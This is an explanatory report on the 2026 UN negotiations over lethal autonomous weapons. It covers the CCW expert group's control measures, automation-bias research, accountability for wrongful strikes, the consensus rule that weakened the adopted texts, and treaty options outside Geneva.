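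The last measure in the July list was the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The December text allowed states to provide this through timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. The alternatives matter because an enemy can jam the radio link an operator needs to stop the weapon, but a timer inside the munition would still work. However, a timer can't take account of changes after launch, so if civilians board a targeted bus ten minutes later, a munition set to disable itself after an hour will keep searching for the bus.

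Delegations never agreed whether these measures were obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were required, even if the details varied. Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations, and Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Norway praised the chair's opening phrase because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan said that if states could not make the list mandatory, they should not make it optional either. Bangladesh feared the language would turn essential safeguards into options.

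The ambiguity helped the group reach consensus, but it leaves a government free to choose which measures to adopt. Turkey cited the paragraphs on the bans, lawful use and legal reviews as examples of where "must" expressed existing obligations, but it did not cite paragraph 36.

### An illustrative search for military trucks

A simple calculation shows what limits on area and time can achieve. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

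Suppose an autonomous munition searches for military trucks in a district where 0.5 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and its software misidentifies 2% of those vehicles as targets. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the arrival rate multiplied by the area, the time and the error rate. For a four-hour search of 20 square kilometres, that is 0.5 × 20 × 4 × 0.02, or 0.8. For a half-hour search of 5 square kilometres, it is 0.025.

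| Search | Civilian vehicles entering | Expected wrongful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km² for 4 hours | 40 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a supervisor who stops half the errors | 40 | 0.4 |
| 5 km² for 4 hours | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 km² for half an hour | 1.25 | 0.025 |

If the errors are independent, the long search has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful attack, and the short search has about a 2.5% chance. The software is equally accurate in both. To make the long search as safe as the short one through supervision alone, a person would have to catch about 97% of the software's mistakes. To achieve this through better recognition alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from one in 50 to one in 1,600.

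Limits set in advance can therefore matter more than a person watching a screen. They give the machine fewer chances to make a mistake, and they work even if the operator is tired or the radio link fails. The commander also has time to think when choosing them, and can perhaps check when the market closes.

The calculation overstates the advantage of the short search because it counts vehicles that enter the area but not those already there. If two civilian vehicles per square kilometre were parked in the district at the start, the long search would begin with 40 of them and the short search with ten. The expected wrongful attacks would rise to 1.6 for the long search and 0.225 for the short one. The short search would still be safer, but by a factor of seven instead of 32, because cutting the duration does not reduce the risk to vehicles that the munition sees in its first minutes.

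A commander may also repeat the short search. Thirty-two short searches would cover as many square-kilometre-hours as the long one and produce the same 0.8 expected wrongful attacks. The benefit lasts only if someone uses the pauses between searches to look at new information, or if the commander picks places and times with little civilian traffic. The short search will also find fewer enemy trucks, so an army may resist the limit.

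The calculation treats errors as independent, though they often will not be. Software that mistakes one model of delivery van for a military truck will probably make the same mistake about the next van of that model. The calculation also counts attacks rather than people, so a strike on a full bus counts the same as a strike on an empty car. And it leaves out bystanders near a correctly identified military truck, whom the rule of proportionality still protects.

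### Whether the person at the screen would notice

The table assumes that the supervisor stops half the errors. Psychological experiments on how well people catch a machine's mistakes give reason to doubt this. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice "automation bias".

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform tasks in a simple flight simulator. Some worked with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The aid also sometimes gave wrong instructions, and students followed these about 65% of the time, even though they could have checked them against instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

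*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) came closer to the military case. More than 500 people took part in two experiments that simulated drone strikes. They briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire. Before they made their final decision, a robot gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their choice in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

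We can't tell from either experiment how often a trained soldier would overlook a weapon's mistake. The participants were not soldiers, nobody could die, and the drone task was hard enough that an unsure person might reasonably welcome a second opinion. But soldiers are often unsure too, and usually have less time. If a supervisor let through 65% of errors, as the students did with the wrong instructions, we would still expect 0.52 wrongful attacks from the long search. The rate from a flight simulator may not apply on a battlefield, so this figure is only a rough guide to how little protection a supervisor might add.

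Critics conclude that a state could put a person at the screen, claim human control and change almost nothing. Delegates raised the same concern in September. Nigeria did not want to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", whether "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that people's role might become merely remote or procedural. The July 2024 draft would have covered some of these cases, because its definition of autonomous weapons included those that needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed this wording in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The December 2025 text no longer contained that sentence, so the measures in paragraph 36 may not apply at all where a person approves every target within seconds.

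Defenders of human supervision answer that good design and training can make it effective, and some evidence supports them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Respondents who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. In a flight-simulator study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

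But training may work better for some jobs than for others. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not help them notice problems that the computer had failed to flag. Working in two-person crews rather than alone reduced neither kind of error. Training might therefore help an officer who must approve each target, which is similar to receiving an instruction, but it may not help a supervisor who must spot mistakes while the weapon acts by itself.

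Designing the weapon to pause and consult an operator in doubtful cases can partly avoid this problem, because the operator may catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Pausing does not help when the software is wrong but registers no doubt, and it is impractical against missiles seconds away. This argument is therefore convincing for a slow search with a working radio link, but weak for a fast weapon or one without a link. Control of those weapons has to come mainly from limits on targets, area and time.

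### Testing, prediction and explanation

Commanders can set sensible limits only if they know how the weapon behaves. The commander in the example needed to know the 2% error rate, which has to come from tests. Under the December draft, states should review new weapons and significant modifications for legality, test them in realistic simulations, train the people who command and operate them, and reduce bias in data and automation bias.

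Most of these measures were advice, introduced by "should". In the January consultation, some participants said that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for an introductory phrase that set the measures apart from states' "legal obligations" to be deleted, because it wanted the text to become binding. By 4 September, however, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", as Turkey's list shows.

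The conditions of a test matter as much as the number of trials. To be 95% confident that the munition misidentifies fewer than 2% of civilian vehicles, testers would need it to identify about 150 of them in a row correctly. For an error rate below one in 1,600, they would need about 4,800. Even then, the result would apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test. Results from trucks on a dry proving ground may not predict how well the munition identifies muddy trucks in smoke, or military vehicles that an enemy has painted to look civilian. In the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of 2 September, Mexico's delegate argued for realistic simulations because tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

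A longer dispute concerned four properties a weapon should have. A predictable weapon does what its users expect in given conditions, and a reliable one does so consistently. Traceability means investigators can reconstruct which data and instructions led to a strike. Explainability means people can understand why the weapon chose a target. For the munition in the example, a trace might show that the camera recorded a white van at 11:42 and the software classified it as a military truck. An explanation might be that the software mistook the roof rack for a rocket launcher.

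These requirements were added to the text and removed more than once. Under an earlier version, states were to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The text discussed in January 2026 lacked this clause, and Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft included all four properties, and the ICRC wanted states to keep them. On 3 September, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL, and tried to keep them by adding clarifications. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text omits them and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions.

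According to the chair's account to the preparatory meeting, the text still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had already softened this requirement on 3 September, reasoning that a state can ensure that a weapon is possible to understand, but cannot easily ensure that people understand it. An army could therefore comply by providing a good manual, even if a particular commander had not read it.

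The loss is greater for traceability and explainability than for predictability and reliability. Paragraph 32 of the July draft bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, which overlaps with predictability and reliability. If the final wording has the same effect, a commander still may not launch a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. No ban overlaps in this way with traceability and explainability, which matter most after something has gone wrong.

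Human Rights Watch also found that the adopted text no longer mentioned design and development. The December draft had required states to take its bans and control measures into account at those stages. The deletion weakens the argument that good design will restore human control, since a commander cannot use a recall link or a self-destruct timer that the engineers never installed. Legal reviews may catch missing features, but by then a redesign may be expensive and the army may be impatient for the weapon.

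### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Human control is also meant to ensure that someone can be held responsible. IHL places duties on states and people, and courts cannot punish a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Panama's delegate said in September that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

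Criminal courts usually convict people for harm they intended or for a serious risk they knowingly took. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, the commander may lack the necessary intent. The programmer wrote the code years earlier, and the manufacturer may have met every specification. Each contributed to the deaths, but a court may be unable to convict any of them. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint in March 2026, In den Bosch said that some governments want new rules to close such supposed gaps.

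Opponents of new rules reply, reasonably, that armies need to apply the law they already have. States remain responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. Commanders remain responsible for their decision to use a weapon, as they are when they use artillery that sometimes misses. The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and called for understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and for investigations of possible violations.

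The search for trucks suggests that each side is partly right. A commander might know the 2% error rate and the amount of traffic, and still choose the search with 0.8 expected wrongful attacks when a smaller one would have served. If the munition then destroys a family car, investigators can ask why the commander took that risk. If the commander chose the short search, about one mission in 40 would still be expected to hit a civilian vehicle. After such a hit, it may be that everyone acted reasonably and nobody committed a crime. Human control, like every other rule of war, cannot guarantee that someone is to blame for every death.

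The gap is more troubling when knowledge never reached anyone who could act on it. The manufacturer might have known about the delivery vans but not told the army, or the weapon might have kept no record of what its sensors detected. Investigators may then focus on the supervisor, who is easy to identify and had a stop button. But a supervisor with ten seconds to react and no reason to doubt what the screen showed had little chance to prevent the strike.

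## How consensus decision-making weakened the rules

When the expert group opened its final session on 31 August 2026, the chair's draft still contained several control measures that governments had debated for three years. The report the group adopted at the end of that week did not include them, largely because of the consensus rule. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a text, so the chair has to satisfy the least willing delegation, even if few or no others agree with it.

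Even a popular text can fail under such a rule. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 28% (0.99^128), though the same text would win any vote by a wide margin. Real objections are not independent, since a government may keep quiet to avoid standing alone or because it expects an ally to object first. It is therefore hard to tell from one country's objection how many others silently opposed the text.

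### The last week of drafting

The largest loss was the July draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week after the session, Brazil's delegate said the adopted report fell short of recognising the ban, and the ICRC's delegate said the ban had broad support but had not survived. With the ban and the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed, the report relies mainly on existing IHL to stop a commander from launching an unpredictable weapon.

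The rule against weapons changing their own missions seems to have disappeared in the last few hours of the talks. On 4 September, Turkey's delegate still referred to a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. In den Bosch then suspended the formal meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" (a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting overrun its deadline) and asked delegations to return at 7.30 pm. A week later, Norway's delegate listed human authorisation of material changes to mission and target parameters among the measures missing from the final text, and France's delegate said limits on such changes were missing too. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons. The US delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on when such reviews are necessary.

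Other provisions survived with qualifications. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that the adopted measures include the ability to stop or disable a weapon, but only as far as feasible. It also says that the exception for targets chosen by people applies only when they have determined both the specific target and the timing of the attack. That was a partial gain for Ireland and Brazil, which had worried about long delays between choosing a target and striking it, although the wording on timing resembles a US proposal.

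It is harder to establish who asked for each cut, because delegations settled the disputed paragraphs in informal sessions. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, accuses the United States and Russia of gradually weakening the text, and Human Rights Watch also names both. But more countries objected in the public meetings. Israel, for example, tried to loosen the list of control measures, and Canada denied that the measures were existing obligations.

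Turkey recorded its own reading of the text instead of blocking it. Its delegate said that "must" reflected only the obligations each state already had. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, she added that Turkey's acceptance did not mean it acknowledged settled rules of customary law, which bind all states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Without that statement, another government could later cite the report as evidence that Turkey had accepted rules from Additional Protocol I, which it never joined. She also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data.

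Such a statement is less damaging than a deletion because the word stays in the text for everyone else. But it weakens any later claim that "must" is common ground, because Turkey has already explained why it isn't.

### What governments wanted next

The September report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, which would have to agree by consensus on a new mandate setting out what the expert group must produce and by when. In the final session, Brazil had called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had done so on behalf of the convention's African parties. Ireland's delegate said that a majority of the parties now wanted negotiations. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) had reported that 42 states were ready to move towards negotiations.

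At the preparatory meeting, Austria, Brazil and Ireland asked for a binding protocol. Norway and Switzerland also wanted binding rules, but would allow guidelines or political commitments in the same instrument. France's delegate said the mandate could be for negotiations, though France would work towards whatever could command consensus. Neither Germany nor Britain called for negotiations that day. Germany's delegate spoke of "advancing and deepening" the work, and Britain's spoke of preserving the consensus just achieved.

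Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States wanted it to spend several years working out how existing IHL applies and what measures would help states comply, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. India supported continued deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technologies or creating parallel sets of rules. Israel was ready to continue the discussion and stressed that the report did not prejudge the outcome.

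China's position was more ambiguous. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* records that China said in 2023 it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states agreed on definitions and conditions were ripe. China defines these weapons so narrowly that such a ban would barely restrict it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in November. But as long as Russia and the United States were objecting, China did not have to show what it would sign.

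The positions of France and Germany are hard to determine from press accounts. On 22 October they joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, which Britain did not back, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of the Guardian. A month later, however, the Guardian listed France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Both accounts may be accurate, because a government can want a firm deadline for negotiating an instrument and still hope that it will be non-binding.

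### A conference without an agenda

The first dispute in November was over procedure rather than weapons. Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak during debates. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on the existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) sets out Russia's conditions for observers in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that it would give one delegation powers that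 belong to the president of the conference. The United States, Britain and Panama also criticised the conditions.

Many governments had expected this. In a working paper on behalf of 49 other states, Australia (2025) had expressed deep concern about attempts to deny observers a place. In September 2026, Russia's delegate had argued that the committee responsible for new weapons should take up new issues only if they already had consensus, and he rejected discussions of explosive weapons in populated areas and of gender on that basis. Under this reading of the rule, one state can stop the others from discussing a subject as well as from deciding on it.

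Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. 日本時事新聞 reports that they also failed to agree on the opening part of the final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. They still discussed autonomous weapons, partly in closed sessions. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several countries that are not parties to the convention.

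### The rival mandates

Governments had brought very different plans to Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to draft a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of discussing them again beforehand. A second plan, in a conference paper, allowed two years. Løvold writes that a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

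The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the timetable and said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

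| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year plan in the conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Norway's approach in September | A negotiated instrument that could combine binding rules and guidelines | Not specified | Not specified |
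| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The adopted mandate combined the deadline from the two-year plan with the meeting time from the US proposal. This leaves the group 20 days to write an instrument, fewer than under any of the three plans that specified a number of days, though the group had needed 30 days just to agree on the elements.

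### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

Løvold tracked the wording of the mandate over the last two days. Some of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, since the meetings were closed.

- **Thursday evening:** The operative parts of the two-year plan were all in square brackets, which mark disputed words. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". A heavily qualified sentence now made the main task to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
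- **Friday afternoon:** A new text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- **Friday night:** "Framework protocol" became "protocol" again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". A later version dropped the presumption.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text asked the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would bind anyone. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
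- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended shortly before 5:00. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Other delegations could not check this, but if it was true, no argument made in Geneva that night could have changed Russia's answer.

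The change of verb attracted most of the attention but may matter least, since delegations that elaborate an instrument by consensus will still bargain over every line. The loss of "protocol" matters more, because supporters of binding rules must now win the argument for them again at the end of the process. The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" also allows a government to say that a document containing neither would fulfil the mandate.

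### What the conference adopted

The parties endorsed the September elements and instructed the group to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". According to 日本時事新聞's description of the final document, the instrument should specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help, and whether states need to codify the law or develop it further.

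This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements, and further than the previous review conference in 2021, which only agreed to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

The group will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will then report on progress to the parties, who meet on 10–12 November. The group's final report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting and must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. A state that opposes a protocol will have two chances to stop it, first when the group agrees on its recommendation and again when the parties act on it. The next review conference is due in 2031.

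Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the outcome but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal.

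### Who blocked what

Press reports agree that Russia obstructed the conference but disagree on how much blame the United States deserves. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026), published on the last scheduled day, also blames Russia in its headline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) refers to "some nations including Russia". Jurist and Løvold blame both countries in their headlines. The diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but thought US delegates were looking for a path to agreement. The final document does not identify the objectors.

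The accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the decisions. Russia blocked the agenda, and the United States had criticised the conditions behind that dispute. Both governments opposed a mandate for a binding protocol, and the US paper of 4 November left little doubt that Washington would have resisted one even if Russia had not. But Løvold reports objections only from Russia in the early hours of Saturday. Without Russia, the conference might therefore have agreed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but probably not a binding one.

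### The argument over consensus

Defenders of the consensus rule say it keeps the main military powers in the talks. In September, Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the gold standard for many states, but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build autonomous weapons did not join. India and South Korea also valued the presence of the major powers. South Africa wanted negotiations, but it too cautioned against moving them to another forum. 日本時事新聞 makes the same argument for Japan, saying that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not join a protocol, Japan would be accepting limits that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons.

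Consensus has also produced results. The group now has a definition of autonomous weapons, which the US delegate said had "long eluded" it, and Russia, China and the United States have all let the definition pass. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, adopted before anyone had used such weapons in war, had 111 parties by May 2026.

According to the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly concerns clearing munitions after fighting ends. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Any state can then gain "disproportionate leverage" by withholding its agreement.

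Another weakness in the defence is that a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia does not need a veto to protect its own forces from new rules, because it could let the others adopt a protocol and then decline to join. The veto instead prevents other governments from using the CCW to make rules for themselves. Objectors still have reasons to want a veto. A treaty can stigmatise weapons they want to keep, as India fears, and over time it may shape customary law, which Turkey tried to guard against. But these reasons do not show that rules would be useless without the objectors' participation.

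Consensus seems to work fairly well for definitions and technical understandings, where every government gains something from a shared text. It works badly for deciding whether to have binding rules at all, because a government that prefers no rules loses nothing when the talks fail. Governments that want rules have to keep offering concessions to get any agreement, and on the last night of the talks they offered several within a few hours.

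The majority also had some leverage, since consensus gives every party a veto. Russia and the United States both wanted the expert group to continue, so Austria or Brazil could have refused to extend it on such weak terms. In September, Panama had proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions, and Brazil had called a simple extension unacceptable. But no state blocked the extension. Without the group, supporters of a treaty would have had no negotiating forum unless they were ready to start one elsewhere.

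## Treaties and declarations outside the consensus forum

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons can also make them outside the CCW. A majority can pass resolutions in the UN General Assembly, a group of willing states can write its own treaty, and any government can endorse a declaration of principles. States that object can stay out but cannot stop the others. However, the rules may then not cover the armed forces most likely to use the weapons.

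### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (committee) |
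| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (Assembly) |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 (29 October) | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee) |

Small changes in the vote totals may only reflect which states were present. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the 2024 rise from 161 to 166 yes votes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which voted yes in the second round.

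Support has hardly changed, but the countries in opposition have. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, although its delegate said it would not support a parallel process that undermined the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By December 2025 the United States was voting against, as was Israel, which had abstained in 2023. India opposed the first resolution, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) does not list it among the opponents or abstainers two years later. China abstained both times.

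The sponsors have meanwhile asked for more. In 2023 they requested only a report by the secretary-general on states' views. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) notes that the report reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. The 2024 resolution arranged informal talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) points out were the first open to all states. Ninety-six attended in May 2025. The next resolution disappointed the campaign because it encouraged "further exchanges" without scheduling any. In October 2026 the sponsors called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). They got 163 votes in committee, one fewer than for the 2023 request, so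 the stronger wording seems to have lost them very little support.

None of these resolutions requires a government to give up or limit a weapon. The General Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff, which is why the report and the New York talks went ahead, but on matters like this it can only make recommendations to states. About three weeks after the October vote, the CCW's parties removed the word "negotiate" from their new mandate.

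Voting for a recommendation also commits a government to less than writing a treaty would. Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument by September 2026. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 as supporting or open to negotiating one during the November review conference. The counts cover different groups of states and different periods, but both probably indicate how many governments would take part in drafting better than the 163 votes do.

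The Assembly can adopt treaties and call negotiating conferences as well as make recommendations. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated it. Ten years later Cuba's delegate still objected that the treaty had come too early and without consensus. In 2016 the Assembly called a conference that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, but no nuclear-armed state had joined. A majority could start negotiations on autonomous weapons in the same way, but the sponsors have so far preferred to send the subject back to Geneva.

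### How landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, at a meeting in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Canada acted without a mandate from the CCW, which it did not need. The governments that accepted the aim drafted the treaty, and at the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea. The other governments refused and went ahead, whereas in the CCW the United States could have held up the text until it got the exception. That December, 122 governments signed the treaty without the United States.

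Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some bomblets don't explode at first and kill people later. In November 2006, a CCW review conference declined to open negotiations on a ban. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo three months later, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Diplomats call this the Oslo Process.

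The governments that had left to negotiate elsewhere kept their seats in the CCW. In 2011 the United States and other producers supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted cluster munitions less than the new treaty did. About 50 states refused to join the consensus, fearing that the weaker text would make the weapons acceptable again. Parties to a separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise still block a weak protocol in Geneva.

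### What changed among the states that stayed out

Supporters of these treaties argue that they stigmatise a weapon even among governments that never sign. There is some evidence for this. India has not joined the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but its delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that it supported a world without such mines and observed a moratorium on exporting them. He also said that India had made all its mines detectable, but that cannot be attributed to the Ottawa treaty because the CCW's own protocol requires it.

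Few states outside the two treaties now defend mines or cluster munitions in public. In the 2023 committee votes on putting the treaties into practice, only Russia voted against, while 16 states abstained on mines and 35 on cluster munitions. But states that abstain can still use the weapons, and Cuba abstained on mines because it wants to keep the right to lay them.

The American record is mixed too. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. It renounced their use outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, reversed that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine in 2024. Textron, the last US manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. In 2023 the US government sent Ukraine cluster shells from its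 stockpile. The stigma seems to have reduced trade and production more than it reduced use in a major war.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined. Their withdrawal supports the argument that governments will not keep limits for long if a threatening neighbour ignores them. However, more than 150 states still voted for the mine ban that December.

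### Whether autonomous weapons could follow

A coalition of willing states would already have a good deal of text to work from. Seventy-six governments have said they would negotiate on the basis of the expert group's elements, though most of them said so before the final week of cuts. Outside the CCW, they could return to the July 2026 draft, which includes a rule on effects that people cannot anticipate and requirements that weapons be traceable and explainable.

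Governments might also find autonomous weapons easier to give up than mines. Armies had laid mines for decades and held millions of them in 1997. In November 2026, the Associated Press cited activists as saying that forces in some conflict zones had used drones that can strike independently, but not yet on a wide scale. Few governments would have large stocks to destroy.

Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than cluster munitions. An unexploded bomblet is good evidence that someone used a cluster munition, and its markings may show where it was made, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether software or a person chose the target. Campaigners could still document the victims, but they would often struggle to prove that an autonomous weapon had killed them. A software update could also turn a lawful model into a banned one.

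A treaty without the main military powers would also suit some of the proposed rules better than others. The ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the mine ban, because it covers a kind of weapon that an army can decide not to own. Companies and banks could apply it when choosing what to build or finance. Limits on the duration and area of an attack matter only to forces that use autonomous weapons, so if the states with those forces stayed out, the limits would mostly bind governments that have few such weapons or none.

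Some states that support a treaty might not join the others if negotiations move out of Geneva. In October 2026 Egypt told the First Committee that negotiations should finish "within a fixed, determined timeframe", but in 2023 it criticised the mine and cluster-munition treaties for being written outside the UN. It might therefore accept a conference called by the General Assembly but refuse an invitation from Austria or Norway. The states most involved in the talks are also less united than the wider membership. Of the 26 that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research lists 13 as supporting a binding instrument and eight as not supporting one. The other five had not declared a position.

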